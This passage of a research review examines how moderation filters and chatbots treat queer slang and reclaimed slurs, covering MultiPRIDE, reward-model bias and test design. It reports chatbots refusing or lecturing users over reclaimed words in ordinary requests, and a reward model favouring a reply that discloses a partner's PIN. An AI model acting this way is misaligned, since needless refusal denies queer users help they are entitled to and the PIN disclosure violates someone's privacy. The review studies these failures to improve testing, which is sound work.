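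Sites that write their own rules can try to reduce false flags by changing the wording. Chance and Chang changed the policy for Google's ShieldGemma to state that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. On average, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so some abusive posts would be more likely to get through. Adding definitions helped GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse, so developers need to test each combination of model and wording.

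Only 100 of these posts concern a slur against queer people, and most of the models date from 2024. Current models may do better.

### The MultiPRIDE competition

MultiPRIDE, part of the Italian evaluation campaign EVALITA 2026, was a larger test of whether programs can recognise reclaimed terms. According to Ferrando and colleagues, 19 teams took part. Five native speakers labelled each of the 4,983 posts, which dated from 2020 to 2022. The organisers tried to balance the groups of annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+.

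| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Annotator agreement (alpha) | Best score from text alone | Best score with author's biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.64 | No biographies |

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts, so a program can't score well by ignoring the rarer category. A program that always answered "not reclaimed" would be right for 91% of the English posts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.48.

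The best English system used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms. The best Italian system was a much smaller multilingual model that its team trained for the task. The organisers' small baseline models scored 0.87 in Italian, 0.70 in Spanish and 0.58 in English.

The high Italian scores partly reflect the choice of words in the data. In the test set, the altered spellings "forcio", "forci" and "forcia" (from "frocio", an anti-gay slur) appeared only in reclaimed posts, while 451 of the 456 uses of "trans" were in non-reclaimed posts. A program can classify many of these posts correctly from the word alone. The system described in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) uses little more than weighted counts of words and short character sequences, and it came second in Italian with a score of 0.896, against the winner's 0.898.

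The organisers had also selected posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to find more reclaimed uses. They warn that programs may have learned to recognise those words instead of the writer's intent.

MultiPRIDE also does not measure how well a filter catches abuse, because "not reclaimed" includes neutral uses as well as insults. Most people who write "trans" are just describing someone, so a site that hid every "not reclaimed" post would hide much ordinary discussion of trans people.

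### Guessing that the author is queer

Because the speaker's identity matters, a developer might have a program guess whether an author is queer and, if so, treat reclaimed slurs more leniently. Tedeschini and Fasulo tried this at MultiPRIDE. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 read each author's post and biography and label the author as belonging to the LGBT community or not. They then trained a second model on these labels and combined it with one trained to recognise reclaimed slurs.

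The combination was no more accurate than a single model given the same text. On the development data, its average macro F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the single model. Neither difference was statistically significant. The combined system also labelled some openly hostile posts as reclaimed, including one whose author hoped that the coronavirus would "clean up" a group of gay men and lesbians. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that signals about the author may have outweighed the words of the post, but they could not establish the cause.

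Other entrants gained little from biographies. Adding them lowered the score in 15 of the organisers' 24 comparisons and raised it in 9. The largest gain was 0.034 and the largest loss was 0.155. Some teams blamed biographies such as "Music lover", which reveal nothing relevant. People also often make their attitude clear in the post itself, which leaves less for a biography to add.

The privacy risk is much clearer. Tedeschini and Fasulo used the guesses only to train their system, but they asked DeepSeek directly whether each user belonged to the LGBT community, and it labelled about 40% of users as members. A site that did this would create a list of people presumed to be queer, which an employee, a hacker or a government could misuse.

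The method would also be unfair to people who conceal their sexuality, because their friendly posts would get no protection. Abusers could gain that protection by putting a rainbow flag in their biographies. People can also write harmful things about their own group, and QueerReclaimLex's annotators judged some texts harmful even when they came from ingroup authors.

The benefit is too small and uncertain to justify inferring who is queer. Developers can instead judge a post by the rest of the conversation, the forum's rules, and whether the person addressed objected. Chance and Chang recommend human review for posts that remain unclear.

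### A test that counts both mistakes

A tester can start with groups of four sentences that vary the attitude and the word separately.

| | With the slang | With a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | I met my wife at a dyke bar | I met my wife at a lesbian bar |
| **Hostile** | Get your filthy dyke bar out of our town | Get your filthy lesbian bar out of our town |

A good filter flags only the two hostile sentences. A filter that flags the two sentences containing "dyke" is reacting to the word, and one that flags all four may also treat "lesbian" as abuse. The test should also include drag slang and other terms that are not slurs, along with hostile posts that use them, since abusers can learn the vocabulary. Most of the test should be real posts, because neat pairs of sentences are easier to classify than ordinary conversation.

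Community members should label each post as harmful or harmless twice, once assuming an ingroup author and once assuming an outgroup author, as in QueerReclaimLex. The filter makes a mistake when it flags a post labeled harmless in both cases or misses one labeled harmful in both. Testers should count posts whose label depends on the author separately, because a filter without information about the author can't be right in both cases.

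The tester should report both kinds of mistake for each term and each community, since a filter can have a good average and still block nearly every use of one word. Most terms in SLAyiNG have too few sentences for this. If a filter flags none of seven friendly sentences with a term, it could still wrongly flag as many as 35% of all such sentences (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With none flagged out of 60, the limit is about 5%. Averaging the rates for each term to get a community's overall result keeps a common word such as "slay" from dominating it.

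The next step is to choose a threshold. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Detecting Anti-LGBTQIA+ User-generated Texts*, tested five language models and found notable problems with calibration, meaning that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to how often they were right. A score of 0.9 therefore may not mean a 90% chance of abuse, so a developer has to test each threshold. The invented results below are for 900 friendly posts and 100 abusive ones.

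| Threshold | Friendly posts flagged | Abusive posts missed | Total if a miss counts once | Total if a miss counts three times | Total if a miss counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 15 | 195 | 225 | 255 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 35 | 125 | 195 | 265 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 70 | 88 | 228 | 368 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents 162 false flags but lets 55 more abusive posts through. If both mistakes matter equally, 0.9 is the best of the three thresholds. If missing an abusive post is three times as bad as flagging a friendly one, 0.7 is best, and if it is five times as bad, 0.5 is best. The data don't show how serious each mistake is. Queer users should have a say in that judgment, since both mistakes harm them.

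A site with human moderators can use two thresholds. In this example, it could automatically hide posts that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator. It would then hide 18 friendly posts and 30 abusive ones, and moderators would review another 162 friendly and 55 abusive posts. This works only if the moderators know the slang, so the tester should also give them the sentences used to test the filter.

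To compare two filters fairly, the tester should set each one's threshold so that both catch the same share of abuse, say 80%, and then compare how many harmless posts each one flags. The tester should choose the thresholds on one set of posts and report the results on another, and no slang term should appear in both. Companies can change their moderation models without changing the models' names, so a site should keep the test private and repeat it after every update.

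## Testing how chatbots respond to people who use the slang

Even if a chatbot can interpret every word of a message in queer slang, it may give a worse reply than it would to the same question in standard English. The reply may be less accurate, or it may be correct but cold or come with a lecture about offensive language. The chatbot may also use slang itself, such as calling the user "henny", which some people enjoy and others find insulting. Testers should measure accuracy, tone and the chatbot's own use of slang separately, because a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

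### Does slang draw a colder reply?

The experiment in *Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025) is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that chatbots respond more negatively to queer slang, though the conclusion may be true.

Tint started with 100 slang terms from earlier research and removed those, such as "read" and "queen", whose ordinary meanings are much more common. This left 57, including "slay", "kiki" and "spill the tea". A small language model turned each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for terms with similar meanings. Tint then took 500 random pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora and measured how far each question was from the cluster of slang terms. The measure, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is

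*F*(*t*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

Here *x* is the embedding of the question *t*, *μ* is the average embedding of the 57 terms, and *S* describes how the terms vary around that average. A low *F* is supposed to mean that the question resembles queer slang.

Tint put the questions to seven models that are now out of date, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2. A classifier trained on social media posts scored each answer for 28 labels, such as "joy", "disapproval" and "neutral". Tint added nine of these scores together to get a negative score and ten to get a positive one. For each pair of questions, Tint divided the difference in emotion between the two answers by the difference in distance between the two questions.

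The ratio averaged 0.18 for positive emotions and −0.08 for negative ones, with the same signs for all seven models. Since *F* is a distance, answers became more positive as questions moved away from the slang. Tint interprets the numbers this way in the text, but in the caption to the results table, positive scores are associated with more slang. The caption must be wrong if Tint calculated the ratio as described.

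A more serious problem is that Tint did not choose the questions based on whether they contained slang, so most of them may contain none. A question in standard English can be close to the cluster because of its subject. The 57 terms include "trans", "queer", "coming out" and "toxic", so "How do I leave a toxic relationship?" is probably closer to them than a question about car insurance. A good answer to it would also express more sadness and disapproval. The classifier doesn't identify whom an emotion is aimed at, so it can't distinguish disapproval of an abusive partner from disapproval of the user.

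Using pairs does not solve this, because Tint included Quora pairs that ask different things as well as pairs that ask the same thing in different words. In a separate experiment on language that treats being straight or cisgender as the default, Tint kept only pairs with the same meaning. That would have been better for testing slang too, although few Quora pairs are likely to differ only in their slang.

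The ratio is also unstable, because dividing by a very small difference gives a very large number. The invented figures below show the effect.

| Pair | Difference in distance | Difference in emotion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.50 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.05 | −5.00 |

The average ratio is about −1.64, almost entirely because the two questions in pair C are nearly the same distance from the slang. A straight line fitted through the origin gives pair C very little weight and has a slope of about 0.05. Tint does not explain how the study combined the 500 ratios, and reports no confidence intervals.

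The distances are uncertain. The embedding model describes each text with 384 numbers, but 57 terms can vary in at most 56 independent directions, so *S* has no inverse and the formula does not work as written. Workarounds can give different distances, and Tint does not report which one the study used.

The agreement between the seven models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions. If the questions near the cluster happened to be about sadder subjects, that would affect every model's answers.

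Tint acknowledges that the study did not compare queer slang with other slang, so chatbots might react the same way to any informal language. Tint also did not test whether slang made the answers less accurate. The study is a reason to investigate chatbots' tone, but developers shouldn't cite it as proof of bias.

### Emotional support

Misreading slang could do the most harm when a user needs help. If a trans person writes "I got clocked on the bus", they probably mean that a stranger recognised them as trans. "Clocked" can also mean "punched", and a chatbot that interpreted it that way would recommend a doctor and overlook the fear of being outed.

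*The Colorful Future of LLMs* (Lissak, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) studied how well chatbots support queer teenagers. The researchers collected 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/LGBTeens and had chatbots reply to them. Three queer evaluators read four replies to each of 80 posts: the most popular Reddit comment, one from Google's Bard and two from ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote one of its two replies with an added prompt that gave detailed advice on supporting queer young people. The evaluators answered ten questions about each reply, and the researchers converted the answers into scores from 0 to 1.

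| Quality | Reddit comment | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with added advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the writer's feelings | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Considers personal and cultural circumstances | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Gives accurate information and resources | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gives safe advice | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Seems authentic | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The scoring probably exaggerates ChatGPT's lead. If an evaluator marked a question "irrelevant" to a reply, the reply scored 0, as if it had failed. This favours long replies that mention everything over short, friendly comments. The evaluators also described the chatbots' replies as generic, repetitive and easy to tell from the human ones.

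In a separate set of examples, ChatGPT often ignored where the user lived. A boy who said he was from Afghanistan asked whether to tell his school friends about his sexuality, and the reply did not mention that gay people there can face the death penalty.

These chatbots are long out of date, and the study provides little evidence about slang. Lissak and colleagues found the posts by searching for subjects such as homophobia, depression and religion. Some posts may well contain slang, but the researchers did not compare them with posts in standard English.

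*AffirmativeAI* (Long, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test in which therapists experienced with LGBTQ+ clients write model answers to a set of scenarios, then review a chatbot's answers to the same set. The paper cites interviews showing that LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for purposes such as rehearsing coming out, and are often disappointed by vague advice. The scenarios vary in subject, such as discrimination or relationships, but not in how the user writes. A builder could easily add versions written in slang.

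A chatbot's advice may depend on how a question is worded. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone*, a 2026 report by the US LGBTQ advocacy organisation, describes a question put to Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 about "unwanted same-sex attraction". Promoters of conversion therapy, a discredited practice that aims to make people straight, use this phrase, but so do people struggling with their sexuality. The model mentioned conversion therapy as an approach some people explore. Nobody can tell from this example whether the phrase caused the answer, because that would require also asking the same question in neutral words.

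More recent research on bias has mostly the same limitation. In *QueerGen*, Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026) had 14 models complete 3,100 sentences such as "The nonbinary cousin was hired as a…", with and without the identity label. Older models such as BERT gave the most negative completions for queer people. GPT-4o treated the groups more evenly, while the Gemini 2.0 Flash models were most negative when the sentence had no identity label. As with WinoQueer, a model could do well on this test and still respond badly to someone who uses slang.

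### How alignment could penalise unfamiliar speech

When developers align a chatbot, they often use people's comparisons of its replies to train a reward model, a program that reads a message and a reply and gives the reply a score. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score higher. A common method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

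where *r*_A and *r*_B are the reward model's scores for the two replies.

Suppose a user asks, "What should a baby dyke wear to her first Pride?" Reply A suggests an outfit, and reply B explains that "dyke" is offensive. If 70 of 100 raters don't know the friendly use and prefer B, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores B about 0.85 higher than A. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to lecture. The effect can spread to messages no rater has seen, because the reward model also scores new messages that resemble the ones it learned from.

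Some developers train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model, but the raters' mistakes still affect the result. Lissak and colleagues cite research reporting that alignment has relied on small numbers of Western annotators. Few of these annotators are likely to know ballroom slang unless a developer recruits people who do.

Rules about what a chatbot should refuse could also cause trouble. A chatbot trained never to repeat slurs may avoid the word a lesbian uses for herself. Or a filter in front of the chatbot may misclassify a reclaimed slur as abuse and return a standard refusal before the message reaches the chatbot. Both look like the chatbot's disapproval to the user, so a tester should find out which part of the system produced the reply.

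Alignment also benefits queer users. Lissak and colleagues credit it for the chatbots' supportive and inclusive language. But the same training could lead a chatbot to respond kindly to someone who writes "I am a lesbian" and with suspicion to someone who writes "I'm a dyke".

The best evidence that reward models handle some speech worse comes from research on African American English (AAE), a different sociolect from queer slang. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples, each with a message, a better reply and a worse one. They used a rule-based program to convert the messages and replies into AAE, then checked how often each model still scored the better reply higher.

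All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the message "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" had two possible replies, a refusal and one that gave a PIN. The reward model scored the refusal higher when the message was in standard English, but it scored the reply with the PIN higher when the message was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A chatbot trained with that reward model could become less safe for people who write in AAE.

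Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give AAE lower scores than standard English. On the converted texts, all 17 models scored standard English higher. On 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The lower scores for converted AAE may therefore be partly due to the artificial conversion, which AAE speakers in earlier research had rated only moderately natural. The human-written texts are not ideal either, because they were scored without a user message.

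Mire and colleagues cite Hofmann and colleagues (2024) among earlier studies of bias against AAE in text generated by language models. They also report that reward models favour standard English replies even when the user writes in AAE. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want, since someone who writes in slang may be happy with a clear answer in standard English.

These figures don't apply directly to queer slang, because the conversion program changed grammar and spelling, not the vocabulary that AAE shares with queer slang. A similar problem is still plausible, and a builder can test for it cheaply because many reward models are free to download. The builder could reword the user's message in slang, leave the two replies unchanged, and check whether the reward model still scores the better one higher.

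### Should the chatbot use slang itself?

Basoah and colleagues tested how people who use queer slang react to a chatbot that uses it. They found no collection of modern queer slang with standard English equivalents, so they had GPT-4 write greetings in the style of RuPaul, the drag duo Trixie and Katya, and the entertainer T.S. Madison. They combined the greetings with expressions of moderate confidence, such as "I believe it's". Five online workers then judged each phrase, and the team kept those that at least four recognised as queer slang. Three of the ten phrases in the final study began with "Yasss queen!"

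Participants watched two short videos and answered ten difficult questions about each, such as what colour a woman's watch was. With each question they saw the beginning of a chatbot's suggestion, for example "Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's…", but not the answer itself. They chose whether to use the chatbot's response or work out the answer themselves. The suggestions were in slang for one video and in standard English ("Hi there, I'm somewhat confident it's…") for the other. Participants did not have a conversation with either chatbot.

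The participants were LGBTQ+ adults in the United States who said they understood queer slang and used it often. The team analysed answers from the 406 of 487 participants who thought that one chatbot definitely used queer slang and the other did not use it at all. In a parallel study, Black Americans who speak AAE tried a chatbot that used it. The table shows how the participants rated each chatbot after using it.

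| Measure | Queer slang speakers (406) | AAE speakers (399) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to use the response | 69% with slang, 71% with standard English; not significant | 68% with AAE, 72% with standard English |
| Trust | No significant difference | Higher for standard English |
| Satisfaction | No significant difference | Higher for standard English |
| Frustration | Higher with slang | Higher with AAE |
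| Social presence (warmth and sociability) | Higher with slang | No significant difference |
| Overall preference | Almost evenly split | 70% preferred standard English |

According to the paper's abstract, queer slang speakers relied more on the standard English chatbot. The difference was only about 2.5 percentage points, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.085). On average, they also found the slang-speaking chatbot more frustrating but warmer, as measured by social presence. Both of these effects were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they are much less likely to be due to chance.

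The participants' comments were divided in the same way. The researchers tagged 156 comments on the slang-speaking chatbot as expressing positive feelings, such as finding it fun, and 45 as showing a personal connection, such as "I enjoy being called diva!" They tagged 34 as complaints that the slang was exaggerated and 26 as complaints that it was disrespectful. One participant pointed out that even people who use the slang don't talk like that all the time.

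Those complaints may apply only to this chatbot, which put drag greetings in front of otherwise standard sentences, whatever the question. The participants never wrote to it in slang, so the results don't show how people would react to a chatbot that picked up a few of their own words. The reliance figures are also hard to apply to real use, since participants never saw an answer and the rules gave them no points for working one out themselves.

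Still, the study shows that developers can't assume people want a chatbot to talk like them. Whether a chatbot should imitate the slang is therefore a separate decision from whether it should understand it. A chatbot that understands the slang helps anyone who uses it, and doesn't need a persona to do so. Imitation can sound like mockery, and the chatbot has to predict who would welcome it. A straight teenager who writes "slay" may be puzzled by a reply full of drag slang, and a closeted user may not want that reply where others can see it.

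A sensible default is for the chatbot to understand the slang, answer in ordinary English, and use slang if the user asks for it. It should still keep the words people use for themselves and those close to them. If someone writes "my enby partner", the chatbot would be wrong to reply about "your girlfriend", and repeating "enby" would not be imitating the user's slang for effect.

### What advocates want

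GLAAD's recommendations partly support this approach. GLAAD wants companies to represent LGBTQ people accurately in training data and alignment, and to check that AI agents don't discriminate when they act for users. It also calls for paid collaboration with LGBTQ experts, and for moderation with human oversight and an understanding of "community terminology". Finally, it wants privacy rules that stop systems from guessing users' sexuality or gender identity. A chatbot that switched to queer slang because it had guessed that the user was queer would conflict with this advice.

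This is an advocacy position, and the report does not test whether the recommendations improve replies to slang. GLAAD also cites a 2025 survey of LGBTQ adults in the United States by LGBT Tech, another advocacy organisation. In that survey, 73% were concerned about AI spreading misinformation, 72% about privacy and 71% about bias in content moderation. However, 73% also thought AI could help LGBT people find accurate and inclusive information, and 65% thought better moderation tools could protect LGBTQ users. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show how often chatbots fail LGBTQ people.

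### A test with matched prompts

A tester can find out whether slang itself changes a chatbot's replies by asking each question in several versions that differ only in the slang. In the example below, "gagged" means "astonished".

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Standard English | I was astonished when my pharmacist said grapefruit can interfere with statins. Is that true? |
| Queer slang | I was gagged when my pharmacist said grapefruit can interfere with statins. Is that true? |
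| British slang | I was gobsmacked when my pharmacist said grapefruit can interfere with statins. Is that true? |

The correct answer to every version is that it can, with some statins. The British version shows whether the chatbot reacts to queer slang in particular or to slang in general. Since much queer slang comes from Black communities, the tester should add a version with AAE slang that is not especially queer. People who use each kind of slang should write or approve the messages, and the versions should be about equally informal.

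In this example, the chatbot can ignore "gagged" and still answer correctly. The test also needs messages that can't be answered properly without understanding the slang, such as "I got clocked on the bus. What should I do?" If the chatbot does worse only on these, it probably doesn't understand the slang. If it also does worse when the slang is irrelevant to the question, something about the style is affecting the answer. Messages with reclaimed slurs should form a separate group, because a few refusals there could otherwise account for the whole difference.

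The people who check accuracy should see each reply next to the standard English question, so that they don't know which version the chatbot received. They should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Queer slang speakers should then judge the tone of replies to queer slang, and speakers of the other varieties should judge replies to theirs, all with the original message in front of them. Specific questions can help, such as whether the reply lectured the user, corrected their wording or assumed they were queer, which an automatic emotion score can't answer. If another chatbot does the judging, testers should check its ratings, because in Lissak and colleagues' study GPT-4 rated almost every model's replies as fully authentic, while the human evaluators did not.

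A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should ask each question several times, for example five, and record the most common result. The results below are invented and cover 200 questions.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Patronising tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 184 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Queer slang | 166 | 24 | 10 | 30 |
| British slang | 178 | 19 | 3 | 26 |

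The chatbot gives 18 fewer correct answers when users write in queer slang than when they write in standard English. It gives 6 fewer with British slang, so only 12 of the 18 seem to be specific to queer slang. Most of the difference in tone also appears with British slang. A tester who had compared queer slang only with standard English would have attributed both differences entirely to bias against queer slang.

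To check whether the 12-answer difference could be due to chance, the tester should look at the questions the chatbot answered correctly in only one of the two slang versions. Suppose it answered 20 correctly only in the British slang version and 8 only in the queer slang version. If the kind of slang made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of a difference, but a tester who makes many such comparisons should expect a few to look significant by chance.

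Testers need a separate test of whether the chatbot should use slang itself, with real answers and users who write in slang first. The tester can prepare three replies with the same content: one in standard English, one that repeats a few of the user's own words, and one full of slang. Users then choose between them for both casual and serious questions, because someone who enjoys being called "diva" while choosing an outfit may not want it from a chatbot explaining a test result.
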